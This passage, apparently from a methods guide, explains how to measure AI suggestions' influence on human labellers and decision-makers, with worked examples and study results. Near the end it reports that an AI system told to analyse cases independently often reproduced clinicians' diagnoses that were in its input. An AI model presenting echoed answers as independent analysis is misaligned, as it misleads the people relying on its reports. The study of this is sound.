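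Researchers need to state in advance what they will use in place of "independently correct". One option is the distribution of unaided labels. If 60% of the unaided labels for a joke are "offensive", that label scores 0.6 and "not offensive" scores 0.4. A set of assisted labels scores well if it preserves that split. The result depends on whose labels make up the distribution. Comparing distributions can also miss changes that cancel out, as when ten people switch to "offensive" and ten others switch away from it.

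Another option is to compare people's labels with their own earlier ones. If someone labels the same jokes twice without suggestions and changes 15% of their answers, then changing 25% after seeing suggestions is only 10 points above their usual inconsistency. Switching measures, which count how often people change an answer after seeing the suggestion, need a similar baseline. Consistency shows whether a label reflects a person's stable view, but that view can still be careless or prejudiced.

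A majority label would be a poor substitute here, since it would count 40 of the 100 unaided people as wrong.

### Whether following a better model is a bias

When a task does have right answers, one can reasonably object to treating influence as a fault, because people should follow a model that is usually right. In the running example, the model is right in 71% of its disagreements with an unaided labeller.

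The dispute over one pair of experiments depends on what labels are scored against. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 47 crowd workers to predict whether students would pass a class. They told the workers that a model was 85% accurate and chose 15 practice cases consistent with that figure. In the 36 test cases, they reversed eight correct suggestions, so only 58.3% of the suggestions shown were right. Workers rejected the reversed suggestions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds per case and 67% when they had 25. Rastogi and colleagues concluded that extra time reduces anchoring, which they measured by agreement with the model.

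The second experiment, with 479 workers, measured influence more directly because one group saw no suggestions from the model. The model lacked three facts about each student that the workers could see. It was right on about 60% of cases, and the unaided workers were right on 61.9%. The model and the unaided workers agreed on 62.3% of cases. If their mistakes were independent, they would have agreed on only 52%, so they shared many mistakes even though these workers never saw the model's suggestions.

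The four groups that saw suggestions agreed with the model considerably more often, but their accuracy was almost the same as the unaided group's, between 61.0% and 61.9%. When the model was wrong and its confidence was low, unaided workers were right on 61.8% of cases, and the groups that saw suggestions were right on 36% to 44%. They made up for this on cases where the model was right. The unaided workers had more time on average, but a large gap remained on low-confidence cases between them and a group that had the same 25 seconds.

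In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Collins (2025) objects to calling this a bias. The workers had been told that the model was 85% accurate, and their practice cases matched that figure. To avoid any loss on its wrong suggestions, they would have had to ignore it completely. Collins also points out that agreement doesn't distinguish people who start from the suggestion and adjust too little from people who defer to the model unless they see a clear reason not to. Collins suspects that if the model really had been 85% accurate, the problem would have been that workers followed it too little.

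The suggestions changed people's answers, so these results show influence, though Collins is right that they don't show irrational behaviour. That influence is a problem for a project that needs independent reference labels, whatever the workers' reasons for following the model.

Other studies have the same problem. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue that researchers can call a decision biased only if a perfectly rational person could have worked out the best choice from the information participants received. Taking an umbrella because the forecast predicts rain is not a bad decision, even if the day stays dry. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to find flawed behaviour, only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition to support the claim.

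### Separating how often people follow advice from how well they choose

The share of suggestions that people accept does not determine how good their decisions are, as the expert and crowd projects showed. Schöffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that researchers often conflate the two.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure them separately. It defines reliance as the probability that a person's final answer is the model's, counting only items where the model's answer differs from the person's own unaided answer. It then compares the person's results with those of a rational decision-maker who sees the item and both answers, knows how reliable each answer is on items of that kind, and picks the better one.

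The crowd project from the previous section, whose labellers adopt half of the suggestions, illustrates the method. On 1,000 pages, the unaided labeller and the model would both be right on 595 and disagree on 360. Suppose 90 of the disagreements are over magazine reviews, where the labeller is right on 75 and the model on 15. On the other 270 disagreements, the model is right on 240 and the labeller on 30.

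| Quantity | How the final label is chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | Always use the model, the more accurate of the two | 85% |
| Rational benchmark | Keep the labeller's answer on magazine reviews and use the model's elsewhere | 91% |
| Benchmark at the labeller's own reliance | Use the model on only half of the disagreements, chosen as well as possible | 84% |
| Actual performance | Use the model on half of the disagreements, chosen at random | 77.5% |

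The labeller falls 13.5 points short of the benchmark. Seven of those points are reliance loss, because the rational decision-maker would follow the model on 75% of disagreements and the labeller follows it on 50%. The other 6.5 are discrimination loss, which comes from following the model on the wrong pages. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, here 6 points, to compare studies.

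The distinction affects what a project should do next. Telling labellers that the model is 85% accurate might reduce the first loss, but reducing the second would require helping them recognise that the model is weak on magazine reviews.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three earlier experiments. In data from Bansal and colleagues on law-school admission questions, people relied on the model too much, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting the model's advice on the wrong questions. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the model was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from their answers. The experiment could therefore hardly have shown people improving on the model, however well they used its advice.

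The method assumes that the final answer is either the person's or the model's, which suits a choice between two labels better than an estimate on a scale. It also needs the person's unaided answer to every item, and asking for it may change how they respond to the suggestion. When Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting re-arrest, they found that people who had answered before seeing the recommendation had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

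## Comparing labels made with and without suggestions

The most direct way to measure influence is to hide some suggestions at random. The model suggests a label for every item, and the system saves every suggestion but shows labellers only some of them. Labellers handle the remaining items without help, and their agreement with the hidden suggestions shows how often they would have matched the model anyway. If they match it more often when they can see its suggestions, the difference measures the suggestions' influence.

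This comparison doesn't need reference labels, but it needs a careful set-up. The system should save each suggestion before the labeller opens the item, because a model retrained later may make a suggestion that already reflects the labeller's answer. The system must choose at random which suggestions to hide. If it hid only low-confidence suggestions, the comparison would be between hard items and easy ones. The screen also must not reveal hidden suggestions indirectly, for example through a confidence score or a queue sorted by predicted label. Labellers should know that suggestions are hidden at random, or they may take a missing suggestion as a sign that the model's confidence was low.

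### The comparison in the running example

The labellers are right on 70% of pages unaided, and the model is right on 85%. Suppose the labellers adopt half of the suggestions they see (r = 0.5).

| Pages | Agreement, suggestion shown | Agreement, suggestion hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82% | 64% | 18 points |
| Suggestion right | 85% | 70% | 15 points |
| Suggestion wrong | 65% | 30% | 35 points |

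Of every 82 matches on pages with visible suggestions, about 64 would have happened anyway, so the suggestions added a net 18. If a few suspicious labellers reject suggested labels they would otherwise have chosen, the suggestions must have produced new matches on more than 18 of every 100 pages.

The last two rows require reference labels made without sight of the suggestions. The difference is largest on wrong suggestions because unaided labellers would disagree with 70% of them, but with only 30% of the right ones, so there are more answers to change. These labellers are equally likely to adopt right and wrong suggestions. Dividing each difference by the disagreement on hidden items gives an adoption rate of 0.5 in every row (18/36, 15/30 and 35/70). If a real project found a higher adoption rate for right suggestions than for wrong ones, its labellers would be telling them apart to some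 extent.

Influence improves the labels here, even though people accept many more errors. On 2,000 pages, the model makes 1,700 right suggestions and 300 wrong ones. When labellers see every suggestion, their labels match 255 more of the right ones than they would have unaided, and 105 more of the wrong ones (195 instead of 90). The net gain is 150 correct labels, which raises accuracy from 70% to 77.5%.

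The 18-point difference does not determine that gain. Another group could also agree with 82% of visible suggestions and 64% of hidden ones, but accept 88% of the right suggestions and only 48% of the wrong ones. That group's labels would be right on about 83% of pages.

### How many items the comparison needs

Suppose the project has 1,000 items and hides the suggestions on 200 of them. The 95% margin of error for the difference is approximately:

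margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀]

Here p₁ and p₀ are the agreement rates with suggestions shown and hidden, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of items. With rates of 82% on 800 items and 64% on 200, the difference is 18 points and the margin is about 7 points. The project can be fairly confident that the true difference is between 11 and 25 points, which is enough to establish that the suggestions influence the labels.

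The comparison is much less precise for wrong suggestions. Only about 120 of them are shown and 30 hidden, so the 35-point difference has a margin of error of about 18 points. Reducing that margin to 7 points would take about 7,000 items in total, so some researchers plant errors to get more wrong suggestions.

The gain in accuracy is also hard to measure. It is 7.5 points, with a margin of error of about 7, and an experiment of this size would fail to detect it more than 40% of the time. A project could therefore produce convincing evidence that suggestions change people's labels, but not enough to determine whether the changes make the labels more accurate.

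Hiding half of the suggestions instead of a fifth would reduce the margins to about 5 points overall and 15 on wrong suggestions. It would also leave more labels unaided, and unaided labels are less accurate in this example, so the project would end up with about 22 more mistakes in its 1,000 labels.

### Randomising items or people

The procedure described so far randomises by item, so every labeller sees suggestions on some items and not on others. A project can instead randomise by person, showing suggestions to one group on every item and to another group on none.

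Randomising by item takes fewer labellers to reach the same precision, because each labeller is compared with themselves. Suppose 20 people label 50 items each, and their individual rates of agreement with the model have a standard deviation of 10 points with or without suggestions. If everyone sees suggestions on half of their items, the margin of error on the difference is about 5 points. If ten people see all of the suggestions and ten see none, it is about 10 points, because one group may happen to contain more people whose own labels tend to match the model's. Studies that compare separate groups often need many people. Beck and colleagues calculated that their carbon dioxide experiment, which had eight conditions, needed at least 2,750 annotators.

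When suggestions are randomised by item, a suggestion on one item can affect the answer to the next. If labellers pick up the model's habits, they will agree with it more often even when its suggestion is hidden. In the running example, if agreement with hidden suggestions rose from 64% to 70%, the measured difference would shrink from 18 points to 12. Randomising by person avoids this problem because the comparison group never sees the model's output. It therefore measures the whole effect of working with the system.

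A project with enough resources could do both, never showing suggestions to a few people and hiding them on random items for everyone else. Suppose the first group's labels matched the model's suggestions 64% of the time, and the other group's matched 70% of the time when suggestions were hidden and 82% when they were visible. Then about 6 points of the 18-point total effect would come from earlier exposure to suggestions, and 12 from seeing the suggestion for the current item.

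The Dane County bail trial reported by Ben-Michael and colleagues randomised, case by case, whether the judge saw the recommendation. The judge saw it in 948 cases and did not see it in 943. Seeing it raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. That estimate is fairly precise for this judge, but more cases from the same judge would not show how other judges respond.

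*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied how AI predictions affected the reading of chest X-rays by 227 professional radiologists. Comparing separate groups would have been impractical because radiologists differ widely in skill and are expensive to recruit, so the study used three other designs.

| Radiologists | What each one did | Main weakness |
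|---|---|---|
| 159 | Read 60 patients once each, in four blocks of 15 with different information | Never read the same patient with and without AI |
| 33 | Read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart | Might remember a patient or an earlier prediction |
| 35 | Read 50 patients without AI, then again with it | A second look could change the answer by itself |

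The four conditions were the X-ray alone, the X-ray with AI predictions, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, and all three together. The order of the blocks was random in the first design, so practice and fatigue did not consistently favour one condition.

Agarwal and colleagues also checked for effects of earlier exposure. When they used only the first condition each radiologist met, and so compared separate groups, the results were statistically indistinguishable from the main ones. In the second design, radiologists moved towards a prediction shown in the current session but not towards one from an earlier session. This suggests that a two-week gap was enough here, although the FDA recommends at least four weeks. Someone who labels the same few memorable pages might need longer to forget than these radiologists, who gave probabilities for possible findings on an X-ray.

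### How suggestions changed a crowd's labels

Schroeder and colleagues compared separate groups of annotators, then measured the effect on the score a model would receive. The figures here come from their preprint, which reports 410 annotators; the published version reports 350.

The main experiment used 200 quotations from the New York conversations about health and vaccines. Workers could label each quotation with any of 20 themes, such as "family and friends" as a reason for a health decision. Each worker took part in one condition and labelled about 20 quotations. The control group saw no suggestions. The other three groups saw GPT-4's labels, one as a plain list, one as a list marked as coming from AI, and one already highlighted on the form.

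Five workers labelled each quotation. The share of GPT-4's labels that a majority of them also chose was 40% without suggestions and between 81% and 87% with suggestions. The share that at least four workers chose rose from 24% to between 56% and 65%.

The increase for individual workers was probably smaller than the difference between the first pair of figures, because a majority vote can magnify a change in individual choices. For example, if each worker independently had a 45% chance of choosing one of GPT-4's labels, a majority would choose it 41% of the time. If each worker's chance rose to 70%, a majority would choose it 84% of the time. This measure also leaves out themes that workers added themselves, so it doesn't fully measure how similar the two sets of labels were.

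Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against the workers' majority labels using F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's uses of a label that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct uses that the model finds. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model applies a theme to 20 of 200 quotations, the reference labels apply it to 10, and 8 quotations are in both sets. Precision is 8/20, or 0.40, recall is 8/10, or 0.80, and F1 is 0.53. F1 is a better measure than accuracy for rare labels, because a model that never applied the theme would have an accuracy of 190/200, or 0.95, but an F1 of 0.

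The same GPT-4 output had an average F1 across the 20 themes of .47 against the control group's labels and .79 against the labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as text. The effect was not limited to GPT-4. When the open-weight model Llama 3.1 supplied the suggestions, its average rose slightly more, from .44 to .79.

The gains varied widely between themes. GPT-4's F1 rose from .28 to .82 on trust in community organisations, but on discussion of life after the pandemic it started at .81 and did not rise. One explanation is that workers could move towards GPT-4 only where they would otherwise have disagreed with it, as in the running example. An average score would not show this variation, and researchers would most want people to check independently the themes with the largest gains.

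The suggestions did not save time. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on a quotation without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4. They probably spent some of the extra time answering an additional question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers who saw suggestions reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task, but they did no better on questions that checked basic understanding, so their confidence is poor evidence that they had judged the quotations more carefully.

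The influence could also have changed a researcher's conclusions about the community. Without suggestions, the majority label "basing decisions on data" applied to only 4 of the 200 quotations, making it the rarest of three personal motivations for health decisions. With text suggestions, it applied to 19 and tied for second place. These themes are open to interpretation, so 4 is not necessarily the right number. But a report based on the assisted labels would have presented people in New York as much more interested in data, even though only what the labellers saw had changed.

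### Experts and warnings

Crowd workers may be easier to influence than people who know the subject. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) tested four international policy experts, who analysed interviews about AI policy in India.

In the first stage, two experts worked unaided and produced a joint list of 27 topics. The other two had a list of 22 topics from GPT-4 and produced a joint list of 12, mostly by grouping or removing GPT-4's topics. The model can thus influence people before they label anything, by shaping the categories available to them. All four experts later agreed on a list of 20 topics. Five of these were missing from GPT-4's list, including "policing and surveillance", which the experts defended strongly.

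The difference between 27 and 12 topics probably exaggerates the effect. Individually, the unaided experts had listed 14 and 21 topics, and the aided experts 14 and 12. The unaided pair kept every topic when they combined their lists, while the aided pair cut theirs down. With two people on each side, the pairs may have combined their lists differently just because they liked to work differently.

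The second stage allowed a better comparison. The experts assigned the 20 agreed topics to paragraphs in four new interviews, and each expert labelled one interview with GPT-4's suggestions and a different one without them. Two experts labelled each interview, one with suggestions and one without. Average agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. It was higher with suggestions on all four interviews, by between 9 and 48 points. The experts also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, unlike the crowd workers.

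Choi and colleagues report an extremely small p-value for the rise in agreement, but their test treats each paragraph as independent evidence. Paragraphs labelled by the same expert are not independent, and there were only four experts. The study is good evidence that expertise doesn't prevent influence, but it gives only a rough estimate of the influence's size.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026), which describes a multilingual text dataset, cites both this study and the crowd experiment as reasons to show annotators a model's output only after they have given a first answer. A simpler remedy would be to warn people, which Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tried in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*. Six analysts assigned topics to school improvement plans without suggestions, with suggestions from a language model, and with suggestions plus an instruction to be sceptical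 because of anchoring.

| Condition | Agreement with the model | Agreement between analysts (kappa) | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 54.6% | 0.57 | 74 |
| Suggestions | 73.4% | 0.71 | 71 |
| Suggestions and a warning | 71.4% | 0.69 | 90 |

The warning made almost no difference to agreement. Six analysts are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but the warning clearly did not bring agreement back to the unaided level. The higher speed in the last row may be due to practice, since all the analysts worked through the conditions in the same order, with the warning last.

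The result is not very surprising, because a warning gives people a reason to doubt the suggestions but doesn't help them tell which ones are wrong. An analyst who finds a suggested topic plausible at first may well still find it plausible after rereading it more sceptically.

### Comparisons that miss the influence

Akter and colleagues also compared how often analysts used each of 13 topics in the different conditions. They found no statistically significant differences and concluded that the analysts were not significantly over-relying on the model. This does not follow, because an analyst who follows the model in removing "attendance" from one passage and adding it to another agrees with the model more but uses the topic just as often. The test also had little power, and could easily have missed a change of 10 percentage points for several of the most common topics.

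In the bail data, showing the system's recommendation moved the judge's decisions toward it in both directions, and the changes nearly cancelled out. When the system recommended cash bail, the judge required it in 52% of cases with the recommendation shown and 43% with it hidden. When the system recommended release without payment, the judge agreed in 89% of cases with the recommendation shown and 85% with it hidden. Overall, the judge required cash bail in about 26% of cases with the recommendation shown and about 25% with it hidden, so anyone who compared only these totals would have missed the effect.

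Agreement between annotators is another measure that can be mistaken for a measure of influence. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hateful posts that combine text and images, had annotators label 500 new items without the model's hints. Kappa between annotators was 0.57 without hints and 0.59 with them, and 0.94 in both cases after a filtering step. The paper concludes that the hints had a negligible effect on reinforcing the model's assumptions.

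The similar figures make it less likely that all the annotators followed the hints closely, since that would normally have raised their agreement. But the figures do not rule out strong influence on some annotators. In the running example, if one labeller accepted every suggestion and another ignored them all, their agreement would rise only from 58% to 64%. The annotators also labelled different items in the two conditions, and had already worked with hints before they labelled the 500 items without them. Running the model on those 500 items and comparing the annotators' labels with the hints they were not shown would have tested the claim more directly.

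### More agreement without more accuracy

Following a better model raises accuracy in the running example, but Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists moved towards a better model without becoming more accurate on average.

Five chest specialists provided the reference diagnoses from the X-rays and clinical histories. The AI was more accurate against these diagnoses than 78% of the radiologists in the experiment. The radiologists gave each finding a probability, so the researchers measured influence by the change in distance between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's, rather than by how often their labels matched. Showing the AI's predictions reduced the average distance by 18.3% but did not significantly improve the radiologists' average accuracy. Showing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

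The average combines effects in opposite directions. Seeing the prediction helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and did harm when the AI was uncertain. It also helped when radiologists had been unsure and did harm when they had been confident that nothing was there.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement, which on its own would have limited the benefit without doing harm. They also treated the predictions as independent evidence, although the AI was reading the same X-ray. If a radiologist suspects a problem because of a faint shadow, and the AI gives that problem a high probability because of the same shadow, the radiologist may become more confident and so count the same evidence twice.

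## Asking for an answer before showing the suggestion

In an answer-first design, the labeller judges each item unaided, then sees the suggestion and may change the answer. Collecting both answers from the same person shows which labels changed. Hiding suggestions at random measures their average effect but can't show this, because each item gets either an unaided label or an assisted one.

The labeller first records an answer while the suggestion is hidden, and the system locks that answer. The system then reveals the suggestion, which it saved before the labeller opened the page. The labeller gives a final label, either the same or different, and the system stores it alongside the locked answer. If a labeller enters "not a book review" for the magazine page, sees "book review" and switches, the log records the switch, whereas an ordinary log would record only that the labeller and the model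 agreed.

In a common variant, the system shows the suggestion only when it differs from the locked answer. In the running example, labellers would then see a suggestion on 36% of pages instead of all of them.

### Measuring the changes people make

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for this kind of record in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the formulas. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after right advice:

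RAIR = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that people keep after wrong advice:

RSR = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Suppose two labellers from the running example each label 2,000 pages. Anna switches to the model's answer on a random half of the pages where she and the model disagree. Ben switches equally often but is better at recognising when the model is right.

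| First answer | Suggestion | Pages | Anna's final labels that are right | Ben's final labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1,190 | 1,190 | 1,190 |
| Right | Wrong | 210 | 105 | 180 |
| Wrong | Right | 510 | 255 | 330 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 2,000 | 1,550 (77.5%) | 1,700 (85%) |

Both labellers change 360 answers, so the number of changes does not distinguish them. Anna corrects 50% of her mistakes after right advice and keeps 50% of her right answers after wrong advice. Ben corrects 65% of his mistakes and keeps 86% of his right answers.

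The two measures need to be read together, because someone who always switches scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who never switches scores the reverse. With two labels, anyone who switches at random gets scores that add up to about 100%, however often they switch. A total well above 100%, such as Ben's, is evidence that the labeller can tell good suggestions from bad ones.

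Neither measure counts the 1,280 pages on which the first answer and the suggestion agree. The names for outcomes also vary. A table in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* shows that correcting a mistake after receiving correct advice is called "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. A study should therefore publish its counts so readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

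*The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 124 crowd workers each labelled three news snippets as left, centre or right. For each snippet, workers gave a first label, saw a label and an explanation from the language model GPT-4o, and then labelled the snippet again. Agreement with the model rose from 61% to 72%, but the share of answers matching the reference labels stayed at 47%. Workers changed 51 of 372 answers. Of these, 19 went from incorrect to correct, 19 from correct to incorrect, and 13 from one incorrect label to another.

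Half of the workers saw a one-sentence explanation and the other half saw three bullet points.

| Explanation | Wrong first answers corrected after right advice | Right first answers kept after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 4 of 31 (13%) | 18 of 23 (78%) |
| Three bullet points | 12 of 28 (43%) | 12 of 25 (48%) |

The longer explanations made workers more willing to switch, but apparently no better at deciding when to switch. The percentages in each row add up to 91%, close to what random switching would produce. Workers' confidence also rose by about the same amount whether the model's label was right or wrong.

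These figures come from small groups that differed in more than explanation length, since GPT-4o gave different labels in the two formats for 8 of the 60 articles. The reference labels are also debatable, because each snippet was given its publisher's political leaning, as rated by the news-rating site AllSides, and a short snippet may not reflect that leaning. Two trained researchers who labelled the articles independently matched the publisher's label on 90% and 82% of them.

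Some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the model. Workers changed to GPT-4o's label in 42 of the 51 cases and to a different label in the other nine. A comparison group that labelled each snippet twice without seeing a suggestion would have shown how often people change their labels anyway.

### How a first answer affects revision

The evidence suggests that people who have already given an answer are often less open to a suggestion than they would have been if they had seen it from the start. Without this reluctance, an answer-first design would measure influence very well.

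Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and reported which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight had to record their own findings before they could see the AI's output.

| Measure | AI shown at once | AI shown after a first answer |
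|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (clearer findings only) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (clearer findings only) | 62% | 66% |

The last two rows cover the findings that radiologists are least likely to disagree on, so the reference labels for them are more reliable. Radiologists who saw the AI's suggestion from the start did slightly better when it was right and slightly worse when it was wrong. The AI was 94% accurate overall, higher than either group.

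The overall agreement rates look close partly because only about 7% of the possible findings were present, so most of the agreement was that a finding was absent. On findings that the AI had flagged, the gap was six points. It came mainly from findings that did not need urgent care, where the rates were 76% and 65%, compared with 67% and 65% for critical findings.

The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, and 65 of those changes were towards the AI. When the AI contradicted them, they kept their original answer about 95% of the time.

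Counting revisions may understate the AI's influence. Revisions by the group that answered first raised its agreement with the AI by only about 0.6 percentage points, so its first answers must already have matched the AI on about 88% of findings. The group that saw the AI at once matched it on 91%. The estimated influence is therefore about half a point based on revisions, but two or three points based on the comparison between groups. The second estimate is rough because there were so few radiologists, but a jump in reported findings at the confidence level that triggered the AI's flags also points to a stronger effect when the AI appeared at once.

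The error could be much larger in a labelling project. Suppose labellers in the running example would adopt half of the suggestions they would otherwise disagree with if they saw them at once, but would switch on only a tenth of disagreements after committing to an answer. Agreement would rise from 64% to 67.6% after the reveal, an apparent influence of 3.6 points. If the project then showed suggestions from the start, agreement would be 82%, an influence of 18 points.

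Fogliato and colleagues discuss several reasons why people might stick to a first answer. Reopening a finished analysis takes effort, and people may feel uncomfortable contradicting themselves. Fogliato and colleagues also cite research in which people who reversed a decision felt more regret afterwards, even though reversing had led to better outcomes. An experienced radiologist may also have good reasons to trust their own reading, so a low revision rate doesn't necessarily indicate stubbornness.

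#### When people do revise

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people to judge from witness testimony whether defendants were probably guilty. Each person judged three cases, and a simulated AI gave the wrong assessment in the last one. In that case, 66.2% of people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing it. Seeing the assessment first helped in the two cases where the AI was right. Of the people who saw it first, 63.2% judged both cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged before seeing it.

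The people who had judged first then saw the AI's wrong assessment and chose whether to confirm or modify it. Their accuracy fell to 43.2%, which was not significantly different from the other group's 34.2% at the same step. At least 17 of the 49 people who had started with the right answer must have abandoned it. Asking for an answer first had produced much better unaided judgements, but most of that advantage disappeared once people saw the AI's assessment.

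The interface may explain why these people revised so much more than the radiologists did. In the second step they responded to the AI's assessment, which stood unless they modified it, whereas the radiologists' default was their own earlier answer. To preserve independent judgement, a project should probably make the locked answer the default.

The scale also affected the results. People could choose a high, medium or low probability of guilt, and "medium" always counted as wrong. Only 25 of the 150 accepted the AI's wrong assessment, while 67 ended up at "medium". Labellers choosing between "book review" and "not a book review" have no middle option. A second experiment with 260 people used a scale from 0 to 100 for the unaided judgement and found the same kind of effect. When the testimony pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, the average probability of guilt was 18 among people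 who had not seen the AI's assessment and 28 among those who had.

Doctors also revised their answers in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), in which 70 clinicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first, using only conventional resources such as medical reference sites, scored 75% initially and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis.

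The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant, and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points, so it gives little guidance on which order produces better diagnoses. It does show that people who have answered first can still improve their answers. On the most practical questions, the final diagnosis and the next steps, scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

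These clinicians had more reason to reconsider than the radiologists did. The AI explained its analysis, compared it with theirs and criticised each diagnosis. They could then discuss the case with it. The radiologists saw only a flag and a confidence score for each finding.

How much people revise their answers after seeing a suggestion depends heavily on the task and interface, so no standard correction can convert revision into the influence suggestions would have if people saw them from the start. A project can measure that influence directly by showing the suggestion immediately on a random share of items. It can then compare how often people's answers match the suggestion on those items with how often the answers locked before the suggestion appeared match it on the rest.

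Answering first may not add much time. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, radiologists in both groups averaged just over three minutes per X-ray. In the trial of clinicians, those who answered first averaged 688 seconds per case and the others averaged 631, a difference that was not statistically significant. Labelling a web page takes much less time, so an extra click and a second look might increase the time by a larger proportion.

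### Revealing the suggestion only on disagreement

Showing suggestions only when they contradict the labeller lets people save their attention for the items that seem to need it. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this with 86 people who judged whether two photographs showed the same person. An AI system was right on 92.5% of the pairs. Each person judged some pairs without advice, some with the AI's answer visible, and some where the AI's answer appeared only if they had first given a different one.

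With the last method, people's final answers were right 93.2% of the time, which was slightly more often than the AI's but not significantly more often than when people saw the advice immediately. They switched in 43.6% of disagreements. The published percentages imply that they corrected about 59% of their mistakes after right advice and kept about 84% of their right answers after wrong advice. These two rates add up to 143%, compared with the 100% expected from switching at random, which suggests that people were considerably better than chance at choosing when to switch.

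The method's weakness is that people get no chance to reconsider a mistake they share with the AI, because they receive no advice when their first answer matches the AI's. When the AI was wrong, people's first answer was the same wrong answer 25.6% of the time.

When there are only two possible labels, a wrong suggestion can contradict only a right answer, so showing it after the person has answered can only make the final labels worse. On pairs where the AI was wrong, about 74% of people's first answers were right, but only about 62% of their final answers were. When people saw the AI's answer from the start, they were right on about 72% of such pairs. Asking first made up for this loss on the much larger number of pairs where the AI was right.

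In the running example, shared mistakes would go unnoticed on 90 of every 2,000 pages, or on more if the labeller and the model tended to fail on the same hard pages. It would help to have a second labeller, who sees neither answer, label a random sample of the pages on which the two agreed.

People can also learn from the absence of a suggestion. Kokje and colleagues told people that the AI's answer would appear only if it differed from theirs, so when nothing appeared, they could infer that the answers matched. With two labels, people who know this rule learn the model's answer to every item, so they can still learn how the model tends to label even when most suggestions are hidden.

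Another option is to let people decide when to see the suggestion. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 80 people could request the AI's answer, and did so on 26.5% of pairs. They agreed with it more when they had requested it than when it appeared automatically, but their overall accuracy was about the same. A project could not use this difference in agreement to measure influence, because people are more likely to ask for help when they are unsure.

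#### An annotation project that uses this order

The language-learning company Duolingo used a version of this procedure to build *WhoSaidIt*. The dataset contains short sentences in 11 languages, each labelled with what it implies about the speaker, such as that they are an adult or a vegetarian. For each language, one trained annotator labelled the sentences before anyone considered a language model's output. A senior expert then reviewed selected cases in which the annotator and the model disagreed, along with a random sample. The expert kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

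If an expert makes the revision, annotators don't have to overrule themselves, but the model's answer may still influence the expert. Reviewing disagreements can also raise the model's measured accuracy if the same labels are later used to test it.

GPT-4o had also influenced the project before the annotators began. The team had used it to look for patterns in earlier labels, and language experts had used its output to write more detailed guidelines. Having annotators lock in an answer before they see the suggestion does not remove this kind of influence. It also affected the policy experts who started from GPT-4's list of topics.

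### Keeping the person's answer from the model

Asking labellers to answer first keeps the suggestion from influencing their initial answers, but those answers can still influence the suggestion if they are included in the model's input. Everett and colleagues found this problem in their trial, where clinicians who answered first pasted the case and their answers into the AI system together. The system was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the clinician's answers.

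The researchers checked a random sample of 58 cases, half from each group. When the AI had received the clinician's answers, 48% of its supposedly independent analyses included all three of the clinician's diagnoses. When it had not, only 3% included all three diagnoses from a clinician who had worked on the same case. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

Everett and colleagues made this comparison after noticing the pattern in the transcripts, and the sample covered only two of the six medical cases, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the difference is large, and it shows that an instruction to ignore the person's answer is not a reliable safeguard.

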